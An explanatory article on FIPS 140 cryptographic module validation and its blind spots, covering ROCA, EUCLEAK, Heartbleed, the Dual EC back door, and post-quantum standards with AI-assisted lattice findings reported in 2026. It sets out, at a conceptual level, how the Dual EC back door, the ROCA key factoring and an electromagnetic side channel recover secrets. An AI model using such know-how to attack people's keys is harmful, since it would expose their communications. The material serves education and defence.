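A certificate authority can pass its audit and still run faulty cryptographic software. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run a separate scheme, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which certifies software and hardware against FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. NIST's *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods* explains that NIST replaces some of that standard's annexes with its own rules, such as its list of approved algorithms.

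### From laboratory to certificate

The manufacturer first draws a boundary around the module, which may be a whole router, a single chip or one software library. The tests cover only what is inside the boundary, all of which must meet the standard. The manufacturer then hires an accredited laboratory. Lawlor (2025), in slides for an OpenSSL conference, counts 23 such laboratories worldwide.

Automated algorithm tests come first. A NIST server sends keys and messages, the module returns its results, and the server compares them with the correct answers. For example, given the AES key 00 01 02 … 0f and the block 00 11 22 … ff, the module must return a block that begins 69 c4 e0 d8. In other tests, each output becomes the next input thousands of times, so a single error makes the final output wrong. A separate validation covers the source of random numbers.

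The laboratory then examines the module as a whole. It checks, for instance, that the module tests its own algorithms when it starts and can erase its keys. The standard has four levels:

| Level | Physical protection | Who may operate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | No sign-in required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Users sign in to a role |
| 3 | A strong case; opening it makes the module erase its keys | Users sign in individually |
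| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Users sign in with more than one factor |

A module is rated separately in each area of the standard, and its lowest rating becomes its overall level.

According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, the laboratory submits its evidence with a signed letter recommending validation. Reviewers read the documents, send questions back and may ask for more testing, but NIST does not normally repeat the tests. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) therefore makes a modest claim, that the two governments validate the "testing results" of the listed modules.

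Each certificate applies to one version of a module on the platforms where the laboratory tested it. NIST's *Certificate #5247*, a typical example, covers the Go programming language's cryptographic module at Level 1 and expires on 26 April 2031. It applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and gives no assurance about the minimum strength of the keys the module generates. This caveat usually means the random numbers come from outside the module's boundary. The certificate also lists "non-invasive security", the standard's term for resistance to side channels, as not applicable. A buyer therefore can't learn from it whether the module has cache-timing leaks like those that affected early AES software.

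### How long it takes

Lawlor estimates that testing takes two to four months, but that queues extend the whole process to about a year for a typical Level 1 module. The wait used to be longer, reaching 728 days at the government stage for FIPS 140-3 in May 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by the certification consultancy Corsec. NIST then issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These last two years instead of five and carry "reduced assurance", according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), a notice from the testing laboratory atsec.

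Modules that finished in mid-2026 had still waited about a year. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* in sec-certs, a public database of certificates, shows that an Amazon security chip spent 377 days on NIST's list, 301 of them in the first stage, waiting for a reviewer. Newer submissions get a reviewer sooner. According to sec-certs, the first version of the Go module waited 200 days for one, while the second, submitted in April 2026, waited about 80. The second version then spent three months in exchanges between NIST and the laboratory, and was still on the list in mid-November.

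NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) contained 181 modules on 30 November and gave details of 172. Of those, 69 were under review, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer, and 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer NIST's comments. Hiring more government reviewers would therefore not clear the list by itself.

Vendors were seeking FIPS 140-3 certificates for all 172 modules. NIST stopped accepting most new FIPS 140-2 submissions in April 2022 and moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to the historical list after the September 2026 deadline.

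### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

In October 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, announced a flaw called ROCA in chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips had passed both FIPS 140-2 validation and evaluation under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The chips generated keys for RSA, a public-key system which is secure only if it is hard to factor a large number N into its two primes.

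The primes should be random. To find them faster, Infineon's library built every prime p in the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes or more, and only k and a vary. In a 2,048-bit key each prime has 1,024 bits, but M alone has about 971, so k has little more than 50. An attacker who guesses a knows the remainder of p after division by M. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 can then recover the whole prime.

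There are far too many values of a to try them all, but Coppersmith's method needs only the remainder when p is divided by a number about half as long as p. Nemec and colleagues therefore replaced M with a smaller divisor of M, which left about 2^34 possibilities. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 processor-years, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing, and that a 1,024-bit key would cost less than $100. Vulnerable keys were easy to find, because N has the same structure as its factors and anyone can test a public key for it in a fraction of a second.

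About 750,000 Estonian identity cards had vulnerable keys. Estonians used these cards to sign contracts, access government services and vote online. The government learned of the problem at the end of August 2017 and suspended the cards' certificates in early November. Cardholders could download replacement certificates that used elliptic-curve keys instead of RSA keys.

Known-answer tests are poorly suited to finding such a flaw. They check an implementation's output against the one correct answer for each input, which works for AES, but a key generator should produce a different key each time. Infineon's generator produced real primes and working keys. Its weakness was visible only in the pattern across many keys or in its design, which Infineon had not published and outside experts had not vetted when the laboratories validated the implementation. Nemec's group worked out the pattern from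 the keys alone.

### EUCLEAK: fourteen years of evaluations

Common Criteria evaluators have a broader task than FIPS 140 laboratories. The manufacturer states what the product must protect and against whom, and a licensed laboratory then tries to break it. Manufacturers of bank-card and passport chips seek the highest evaluation levels, where the tests include side-channel attacks by specialists with physical access to the chip.

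Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found a side channel that these specialists had missed. It was in Infineon's code for ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. To sign a message with hash h, the chip picks a fresh secret number k, derives a public number r from it, and computes

s = (h + r × d) / k, modulo a fixed prime,

where d is the private key. Since h, r and s are all public, anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d.

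Dividing by k requires its modular inverse, which Infineon's code found with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions with remainder. How long these steps took depended on the secret number k. Roche held a small probe near the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions and read the timing from them. He worked out the method on a programmable smartcard with a similar chip, then used it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to sign in to websites. An attacker could use a key stolen this way to clone the device.

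The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker needs expensive equipment and has to take the device for a few minutes and open its case. Roche's analysis then took about 24 hours. He advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because phishing is a much more common danger than this attack. Yubico switched to its own cryptographic library in May 2024, and devices with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*).

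Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for 14 years and went undetected in about 80 evaluations at the top levels. Those evaluations were not independent, which makes the failure less damning. His table for the SLE78 chip family lists only certificates from BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, and one entry covers seven successive certificates. Evaluators who have already accepted a library have little reason to start from scratch. Roche also knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of Euclid's algorithm, and he quotes researchers who had considered it safe. Even so, this was the kind of leak evaluators are supposed to look for, and the library was one of the most widely certified in the world.

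Buyers can reduce the danger by not depending on one certified product. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft on protecting advanced AI models from state-backed theft, requires traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, each meeting at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3.

### Heartbleed: a flaw outside the boundary

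Heartbleed, the OpenSSL bug disclosed in April 2014, was a mistake in handling memory, not in cryptography. TLS had an optional "heartbeat" feature for checking that a connection was still alive. One side sent a short message and stated its length, and the other side sent the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual message, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive that byte followed by nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That memory could include passwords or the server's private key.

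OpenSSL had a FIPS 140-2 certificate, but it covered a separate module that held the ciphers, hash functions and signature code. The heartbeat code was in the TLS part of the library, outside the module's boundary. A server could therefore use a validated module exactly as the rules required and still leak its keys. A software module's boundary exists mainly in its documentation, because the module and the code around it usually run in the same process and share its memory. A bug in either can expose the secrets of both.

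### When a security fix voids the certificate

Heartbleed was outside the boundary, so OpenSSL's developers could fix it without changing the validated module. Fixing a flaw inside the boundary creates a new version of the module, which no laboratory has tested and the certificate does not cover. NIST acknowledges that a patch can invalidate a validated configuration even if it changes only the environment the module runs in. A federal agency may then have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a fixed one without a certificate.

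Release schedules make this a routine problem. *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026), from Geomys, the company that maintains the Go module, announced the certificate for version 1.0.0, which first shipped with Go 1.24. By then, Go 1.26 was out with a newer version of the module, which had just entered the queue for certification. Programmers who need certified code can build their programs with the older, frozen version.

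Lawlor notes that procedures exist for updating a certificate after the module changes or a vulnerability is discovered. These avoid a complete new validation, but somebody still has to review the change. NIST has also been trying to automate validation, which it called "heavily manual" (NIST, 2025). *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis et al., 2026) describes a trial with Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft and several laboratories. The participants sorted the standard's requirements into those that need documents and those that need working tests, and built a demonstration server where laboratories can submit evidence in a standard machine-readable form.

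This should shorten the delay, but it does not remove the conflict, because a patched module would still lack a certificate until NIST accepted the new evidence. Comments on the draft closed on 1 June 2026, and Celi and colleagues describe a laboratory demonstration.

### Proofs instead of samples

Known-answer tests also try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can miss rare bugs. Elliptic-curve code, for example, multiplies numbers of about 256 bits on processors that handle 64 bits at a time, so it splits each number into pieces and carries digits between them, as in long multiplication. An omitted carry may affect only one input in many millions, and random tests are likely to miss it. In 2011 researchers showed that an attacker could recover a server's private key by sending carefully chosen inputs that exploited such a bug in OpenSSL.

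Two projects replace these samples with proofs that cover every input. Fiat-Crypto, developed at MIT, takes a prime and a processor's word size and generates code for arithmetic modulo that prime, along with a proof that the code is correct. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. Google uses the generated code in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome.

HACL\*, by researchers at the French institute Inria, Microsoft and elsewhere, is a library of complete primitives, including ciphers, hash functions and signatures. Its authors wrote it in F-star, the language also used for verified TLS code, and translate it into C. They prove three properties:

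1. The code never reads or writes memory outside the areas meant for it.
2. It gives the result that the specification requires for every valid input.
3. Neither the sequence of its instructions nor the memory addresses it uses depend on secret data.

Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python all include code from HACL\*.

The first property would have ruled out a bug like Heartbleed if the TLS code had also been verified. The third would have ruled out a division routine like Infineon's, whose steps varied with the secret, and it also rules out the table lookups that leak AES keys. None of the three would have stopped ROCA if the specification had required primes of Infineon's form, because a proof only shows that code matches its specification. People still have to check that the specification is right and that the algorithm in it is secure.

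The proofs also apply only to the source code. An ordinary compiler turns the C into machine instructions, and its optimisations sometimes make the timing of careful code depend on a secret. The processor may leak secrets through its power use or electromagnetic emissions even when it always runs the same instructions. Fiat-Crypto covers only the arithmetic, so the code that calls it may still contain mistakes. Users also have to trust the proof tools, though far more people use these tools than would ever read one library's code.

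Developers can rerun the proof checker after each change, usually on the same day, whereas a changed module must go back to a laboratory. But a proof does not satisfy the federal purchasing rules. Although the Go module contains arithmetic generated by Fiat-Crypto, its first version spent eleven months on NIST's list.

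## Dual_EC_DRBG: a standard with a back door

Laboratory tests and proofs don't help if someone has built a weakness into the specification. The NSA probably did this with the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC for short). NIST made it a standard in June 2006 and kept it for seven years, although cryptographers showed publicly in 2007 that it could contain a back door.

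### What a random number generator does

Almost every method described so far needs numbers that an attacker cannot guess. AES needs a random key, each side of a Diffie–Hellman exchange needs a random secret, and every ECDSA signature needs a new one. An attacker who can predict these numbers does not need to break the cipher or the signature scheme.

A computer can collect only a little true randomness from its hardware, so a pseudorandom generator stretches it into as many bits as programs need. The generator keeps a secret internal state, and at each step it applies one fixed function to the state to produce output and another to produce the next state. Both functions are public, so anyone who learns the state can compute all the output that follows. Programs publish some of the output, so the output must reveal nothing about the state. In TLS, for example, the browser and server each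 send a random number unencrypted at the start of a connection, and each may then use the generator that produced its number to create secret keys.

### Two points on a curve

Dual EC works on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding together s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP on an ordinary computer.

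The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator calculates sQ from its current state s, takes the x-coordinate (a 256-bit number), drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240. The x-coordinate of sP becomes the next state.

Because P and Q lie on the same curve, there is some number d for which P = dQ. Finding d from the two points would take about 2^128 steps, but whoever creates the points can choose them so as to know d. That person can then predict the generator from a single output:

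1. Try all 2^16 possible values of the missing bits. The right one gives the full x-coordinate of sQ, and the equation of the curve then gives the point itself.
2. Multiply that point by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, the result is sP.
3. Take the x-coordinate of sP, which is the generator's next state.
4. Calculate the next output and compare it with later traffic to confirm the guess.

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) summarise experiments in which they and others attacked TLS software this way. They did not know d for the official points, so they substituted their own points. Using 16 processors, they took under three seconds to break a connection made with one version of BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security. Another version took up to 64 minutes because it published fewer consecutive bytes, which left 32 bits to guess.

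### How it became a standard

The work began in X9, a standards committee for the US financial industry. John Kelsey's *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* says that NIST and NSA employees did most of the work, and that it was hard to get comments from academics because the public could not see X9's documents. Kelsey was one of the two NIST cryptographers named as authors when NIST published its own version, Special Publication 800-90.

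That publication offered four generators, and Dual EC was by far the slowest. At a NIST workshop in 2004, its supporters justified the slowness by claiming "increased assurance", since its security rested on a well-studied mathematical problem. That argument holds only if nobody knows d. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. In an internal draft, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked colleagues, including NSA staff, to check the passage on Dual EC.

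Dual EC also became part of an international standard, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2005. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries voting had approved the organisation's draft on random number generators. The United States objected to the whole draft and supplied a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC with the same P and Q.

### Warnings before and after publication

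In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at the workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Anyone who had that private key could calculate d. Johnson added that generating Q differently would have made it much harder for anyone to know d. He said the NSA had rejected this idea and told him not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood why this mattered.

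Others did understand. In January 2005 two employees of Certicom, a Canadian company specialising in elliptic curves, described the back door in a patent application. By Kelsey's account, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the X9 group the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for validation.

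NIST responded by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points. But as Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) points out, the standard discouraged this and required the official points for FIPS 140 validation. A manufacturer that replaced the suspect points would have lost the certificate it needed to sell to federal agencies.

A second warning was that the generator's output was biased. Each 240-bit output could come from 2^16 different 256-bit numbers, about half of which are x-coordinates of points on the curve. The exact number varies from output to output, so some outputs are slightly more likely than others. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, reported the problem to NIST in March 2006, and two researchers in Eindhoven published a stronger attack in May. The practical effect was small, but a generator fails at its basic task if its output can be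 distinguished from random bits. Discarding many more bits would have removed the bias. It would also have made the back door unusable, because too many bits would have been missing. NIST published the standard in June without this change.

A revision in March 2007 made the back door more useful. Under the original rules, a program could mix extra data into the state before each request, which often prevented an attacker from working out the next state from an output. The revision added another state update at the end of each request, before the new data went in. The official aim was to protect past output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have achieved this without helping an attacker.

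In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, explained the possible back door in a short talk at Crypto, a leading research conference. They showed that whoever generated the points could know d, but they did not show that anyone did. In November Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and that it would not withdraw the algorithm.

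### The Snowden documents and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influence standards, among other goals. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson had found. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. It removed the generator in a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final version in June 2015.

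By then Dual EC was in many more products than its critics had realised. NIST told its outside advisers that more than 50 validated modules contained it, according to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Some of these products may never have used it. In OpenSSL's validated module, Dual EC failed its self-test every time, a bug validation had missed.

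BSAFE, however, used Dual EC by default. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped test the attack on BSAFE, writes in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that RSA's denial was unclear, and that the choice could have been innocent because Dual EC was a NIST standard. BSAFE also had an option called Extended Random, from a 2008 proposal for TLS that an NSA employee had co-written. The option made each side publish more random bytes, which shortened the attack from about 2^31 steps to 2^15.

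### The Juniper firewalls

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen firewalls. Many organisations used these firewalls to encrypt links between their offices. ScreenOS used Dual EC, but with a Q that Juniper said it had generated itself. ScreenOS was meant to pass the Dual EC output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from an attacker, but a programming error made the firewalls skip that step and send the raw output over the network.

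In 2012, intruders replaced Juniper's Q with another. If they generated the new Q in a way that gave them the matching d, they needed only to record traffic to decrypt it. The firewalls kept working normally, so customers had no reason to suspect anything.

Juniper's intruders did not need the NSA's secret, because the design let them create their own back door by changing one constant. This bears on the argument, sometimes made for such back doors, that they give access only to the agency that holds the secret. Ronald Rivest, one of the experts who advised the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, had written that Dual EC's back door was "custom" in this sense, provided the NSA could keep its secret. Edward Felten of Princeton, another of the experts, argued that it made users less secure against other attackers too.

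### What is known about intent

Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) quotes Kelsey confirming that the points came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA". Johnson's email shows that the NSA rejected a safer way of choosing Q, and the leaked documents show that it had a programme to weaken encryption. But nobody has published d or a document proving that the NSA kept it, so the claim that it did is an inference.

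Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly, and did not mind others using different points. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the NSA has never publicly explained the ban on validating other points, the instruction to Johnson or the payment to RSA. The mathematician Peter Woit, in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, notes that George said there was no "proven weakness" but did not directly deny a back door.

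The committee's experts disagreed about how much the record showed. Rivest thought it "almost certain" that the standard contained an NSA back door, and Felten considered it highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to rule out its complicity.

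Rivest and Felten have the better case. An honest designer could easily have generated Q in a way that anyone could check, and the NSA opposed this. The evidence against NIST is much weaker. Kelsey's question to Johnson suggests that at least one of the standard's authors did not know how the NSA had chosen the points.

### Why the 2007 warning did not remove it

Critics could not demonstrate an attack on the official points because they would have had to find d, which was as hard as breaking the curve itself. By contrast, researchers who attacked MD5 published collisions that anyone could verify. George challenged critics of Dual EC to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in practice. Researchers had posted such a demonstration the month before, seven years after the talk at Crypto.

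NIST treated the lack of proof as a reason to keep the algorithm. A NIST staff member later told the experts that the agency should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have a trapdoor, rather than whether it thought there was one. NIST also explained that the Defense Department was already using Dual EC, but this was a weak reason to keep the same points. As Preneel observed, two computers can communicate using different random number generators, so NIST could have allowed new points without disrupting existing products.

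Cryptographers outside NIST assumed that nobody would use an algorithm with such a bad reputation. Bernstein and colleagues write that the research community considered it dead by the end of 2007. NIST's public list of validated products showed that it was still in use, but the size of the problem only became widely known after the leaks. Software developers who relied on standards to avoid having to follow the research were the least likely to have heard the warning.

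### What NIST changed

The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology told NIST to hire more cryptographers, document its decisions and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. It also recommended developing standards through open competitions "where appropriate". Preneel thought full competitions were too expensive to hold for every standard and suggested a lighter version for some. Rivest proposed a team of about 40 cryptographers. Several of the experts also questioned the NSA's unexplained constants for P-256 and other standard curves.

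NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it, and to hold competitions where cryptographers had not agreed on the best approach. It created an appeals procedure, put another $6 million into its cryptographic work and began to revise its agreement with the NSA, which federal law still required it to consult. SP 800-90 had named the NSA staff who helped write it only in its acknowledgements, and NIST said future publications would list all co-authors as authors.

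Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, judged that these procedures might help but were mostly "not enough". He put more weight on independent expertise and a change of culture at NIST. Staff there had been used to companies pushing their patents into standards, but not to insiders trying to weaken the standards.

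## Post-quantum standards and the weaknesses AI found in 2026

NIST's next large competition after the Dual EC affair was for public-key algorithms that could withstand a quantum computer, and it led to three standards in August 2024. Many organisations had still not switched to them in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had found weaknesses in the older cryptography while testing unreleased AI models.

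### Why a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves

RSA is secure only if nobody can factor a large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography is secure only if nobody can recover the secret number s from the points P and sP. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems by finding the interval at which a calculation's results repeat.

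One way to factor N is to take a smaller number a and find how often the remainders of its powers repeat after division by N. With N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the interval is four. Half the interval is two, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With a larger N, the two neighbours share a factor with N for most choices of a, and Euclid's algorithm finds that factor quickly. An ordinary computer is slow to find the interval, which can be almost as long as N itself.

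A quantum computer can put its memory into a superposition, a combination of many values at once, and calculate the remainders for a huge range of powers together. Reading the memory then would give only one remainder, at random. Shor's algorithm therefore first applies a quantum version of the Fourier transform, which cancels out most of the possible readings. The readings that are left reveal the interval.

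For elliptic curves, the attacker knows P and Q = sP and calculates aP + bQ for many values of a and b. Each result equals (a + bs)P, so it stays the same if a rises by s and b falls by 1. The attacker can read s from that pattern.

The work Shor's algorithm needs to break a public key grows only as a modest power of the key length, so longer keys barely help. Symmetric ciphers are much safer, because the best known quantum method of trying keys still needs about the square root of the usual number of steps, or about 2^128 for a 256-bit AES key. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm on real keys, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

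### The competition and its winners

NIST issued its call for post-quantum algorithms in December 2016 and accepted 69 entries a year later. It cut them to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020. This time it wanted several winners based on different mathematical problems. In July 2022 it chose one method for establishing keys and three for signatures. In August 2024 it published standards for three of the four: ML-KEM for keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

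ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A simplified version of ML-KEM works like this:

1. The receiver picks a private list of small numbers, s, and publishes a table of random numbers, A, together with b = As + e. All arithmetic is modulo 3,329, and e is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations for s.
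2. To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations. If the bit is 1, the sender also adds half of 3,329 to the right-hand side.
3. The receiver uses s to work out what the right-hand side should be. If it is only slightly off, the bit is 0. If it is off by about half of 3,329, the bit is 1.

A completely random table takes up a lot of space. FrodoKEM, an entrant that used one, had public keys of at least 9,616 bytes. ML-KEM builds its table from blocks, each generated from only 256 numbers, and its smallest public key takes 800 bytes. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice, or more precisely a module lattice. The structure makes ML-KEM practical, but it also gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

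SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. In the simplest hash-based scheme, the signer prepares two secret numbers for every bit of the message and publishes their hashes. The signer then signs by revealing one secret from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Such a key is safe for only one message, so SLH-DSA uses trees of hashes to link a vast number of small keys to one public key. NIST standardised SLH-DSA as a fallback in case lattice-based schemes were broken, but its signatures are large.

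| Scheme | Problem an attacker must solve | Signature size | Shor's algorithm breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048-bit | Factor a large number | 256 bytes | Yes |
| ECDSA on the curve P-256 | Recover s from P and sP | 64 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-65 | Find short vectors in a structured lattice | 3,309 bytes | No |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Reverse a hash function | 7,856 bytes | No |

### Rainbow and SIKE

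Two well-regarded entrants were broken in 2022. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of the last three candidates for a signature standard. Its public key was a set of quadratic equations in many variables, which the signer could solve because they knew how the equations had been built in layers. In February, Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM in Zurich, published an attack in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. It recovered the private key in 53 hours on average for the smallest keys in Rainbow's second-round submission.

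SIKE was a key-establishment method descended from a 2011 design. It used secret maps between elliptic curves and had unusually small keys. On 5 July NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, posted an attack that recovered a key at the lowest security level in 62 minutes on one processor core. The highest level took 20 hours and 37 minutes. SIKE required each side to publish where its secret map sent certain points, and the attack combined this information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

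NIST had standardised neither scheme, so in one sense the competition had worked. But Rainbow had been public for 17 years and SIKE's design for 11, and SIKE was broken with little warning. Researchers had known since 2017 that the published points helped attackers against some lopsided variants, but the best attack on SIKE itself had hardly improved. Attacks on AES or SHA-2 tend to advance a round or two at a time, which gives users a security margin to watch. Public-key schemes built on rich algebra have no rounds, and one new idea can take such a scheme from apparently sound to useless. A scheme's age matters less than how many people with the right mathematics have tried to break it, and in SIKE's case few codebreakers knew Kani's theorem.

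Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that was a candidate in a later NIST call. One researcher developed the attack with Claude in a week. Claude also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

### The lattice results of November 2026

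On 16 November Anthropic privately gave several cryptographers new results about lattices that an unreleased version of Claude had found. Rumours followed for two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's account of how the title leaked. A cryptocurrency executive posted a hash of the title so he could later prove he had known it. Another man used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

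Anthropic published four papers with computer-checked proofs on 30 November. Three support the security of lattice cryptography. The fourth proves that, as the lattices grow, a quantum computer could attack some structured-lattice problems in far fewer steps than experts had expected. The same day, the cryptographers who had seen the work early released a statement under the name Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) states that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far from feasible.

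This is possible because the result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the work grows as the lattice gets larger. The attack takes roughly n^(p(k) × log n) steps, where n is the size of each block, k measures how many blocks there are, and p(k) is some polynomial in k. In ML-KEM, n is 256 and log₂ n is 8. If p(k) were 1, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 steps, which would be alarming. If p(k) were 16, it would take 2^1024. We can therefore conclude little about any real key from the formula alone. CIRG used AI models to help estimate the actual cost, and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard.

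The way ML-KEM and ML-DSA scale also limits the damage. They keep n at 256 and increase k to reach higher security levels, while the attack gains most when n grows. Aaronson thinks the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the extra computation that a larger k requires.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether improved versions will ever extend to the deployed standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also urged NIST to standardise more schemes with different foundations, even if they are less efficient. Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices like FrodoKEM's, which CIRG considered meaningful evidence of their security.

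Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research and "remains confident" in its standards. These positions are compatible because NIST was judging the algorithms at the sizes people use, while Anthropic was predicting how the mathematics might develop. SIKE is a reason to take the prediction seriously, but an attack that takes more than 2^1000 steps is a much weaker warning than the one Rainbow's users received.

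### P-256 and its unexplained constants

The weaknesses announced in December are a separate matter, and most of the speculation about them concerns P-256. This is the elliptic curve behind a large share of today's digital signatures. It consists of the points that satisfy

y² = x³ − 3x + b, modulo a fixed 256-bit prime.

The best published attack needs about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer. NIST published the curve in 2000 with four others of different sizes. The standard derived b from the SHA-1 hash of a seed to show that nobody had hand-picked it, but the NSA had supplied the seed and never explained where it came from. If the agency had secretly known of a rare class of weak curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. Dual EC made this suspicion more plausible.

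In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number function, which the NSA had started from the computer's clock. This contradicted a long-repeated story that an NSA mathematician had hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes how he confirmed the drand48 origin with his own program. P-256 uses the 1,842nd seed from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

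The discovery leaves little room for a back door. There are about 2^26 seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the NSA could have chosen any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 usable seeds from each, it had about 2^30 options. An earlier theory of how the agency might have planted a weak curve required 2^70 options. However, the NSA published only about half of the seeds that passed its known tests, and nobody has explained what happened to the others.

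Valsorda, who maintains the Go language's cryptography code, concluded that he would now recommend the NIST curves over their main rival, Curve25519. Less than seven weeks later, he advised everyone to stop using 256-bit curves of either kind. He had been right that the seed was chosen honestly. That rules out sabotage, but it doesn't protect against a weakness that affects every curve of the same size.

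### The statements of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the operators of US national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call that night. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed but could not give details (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

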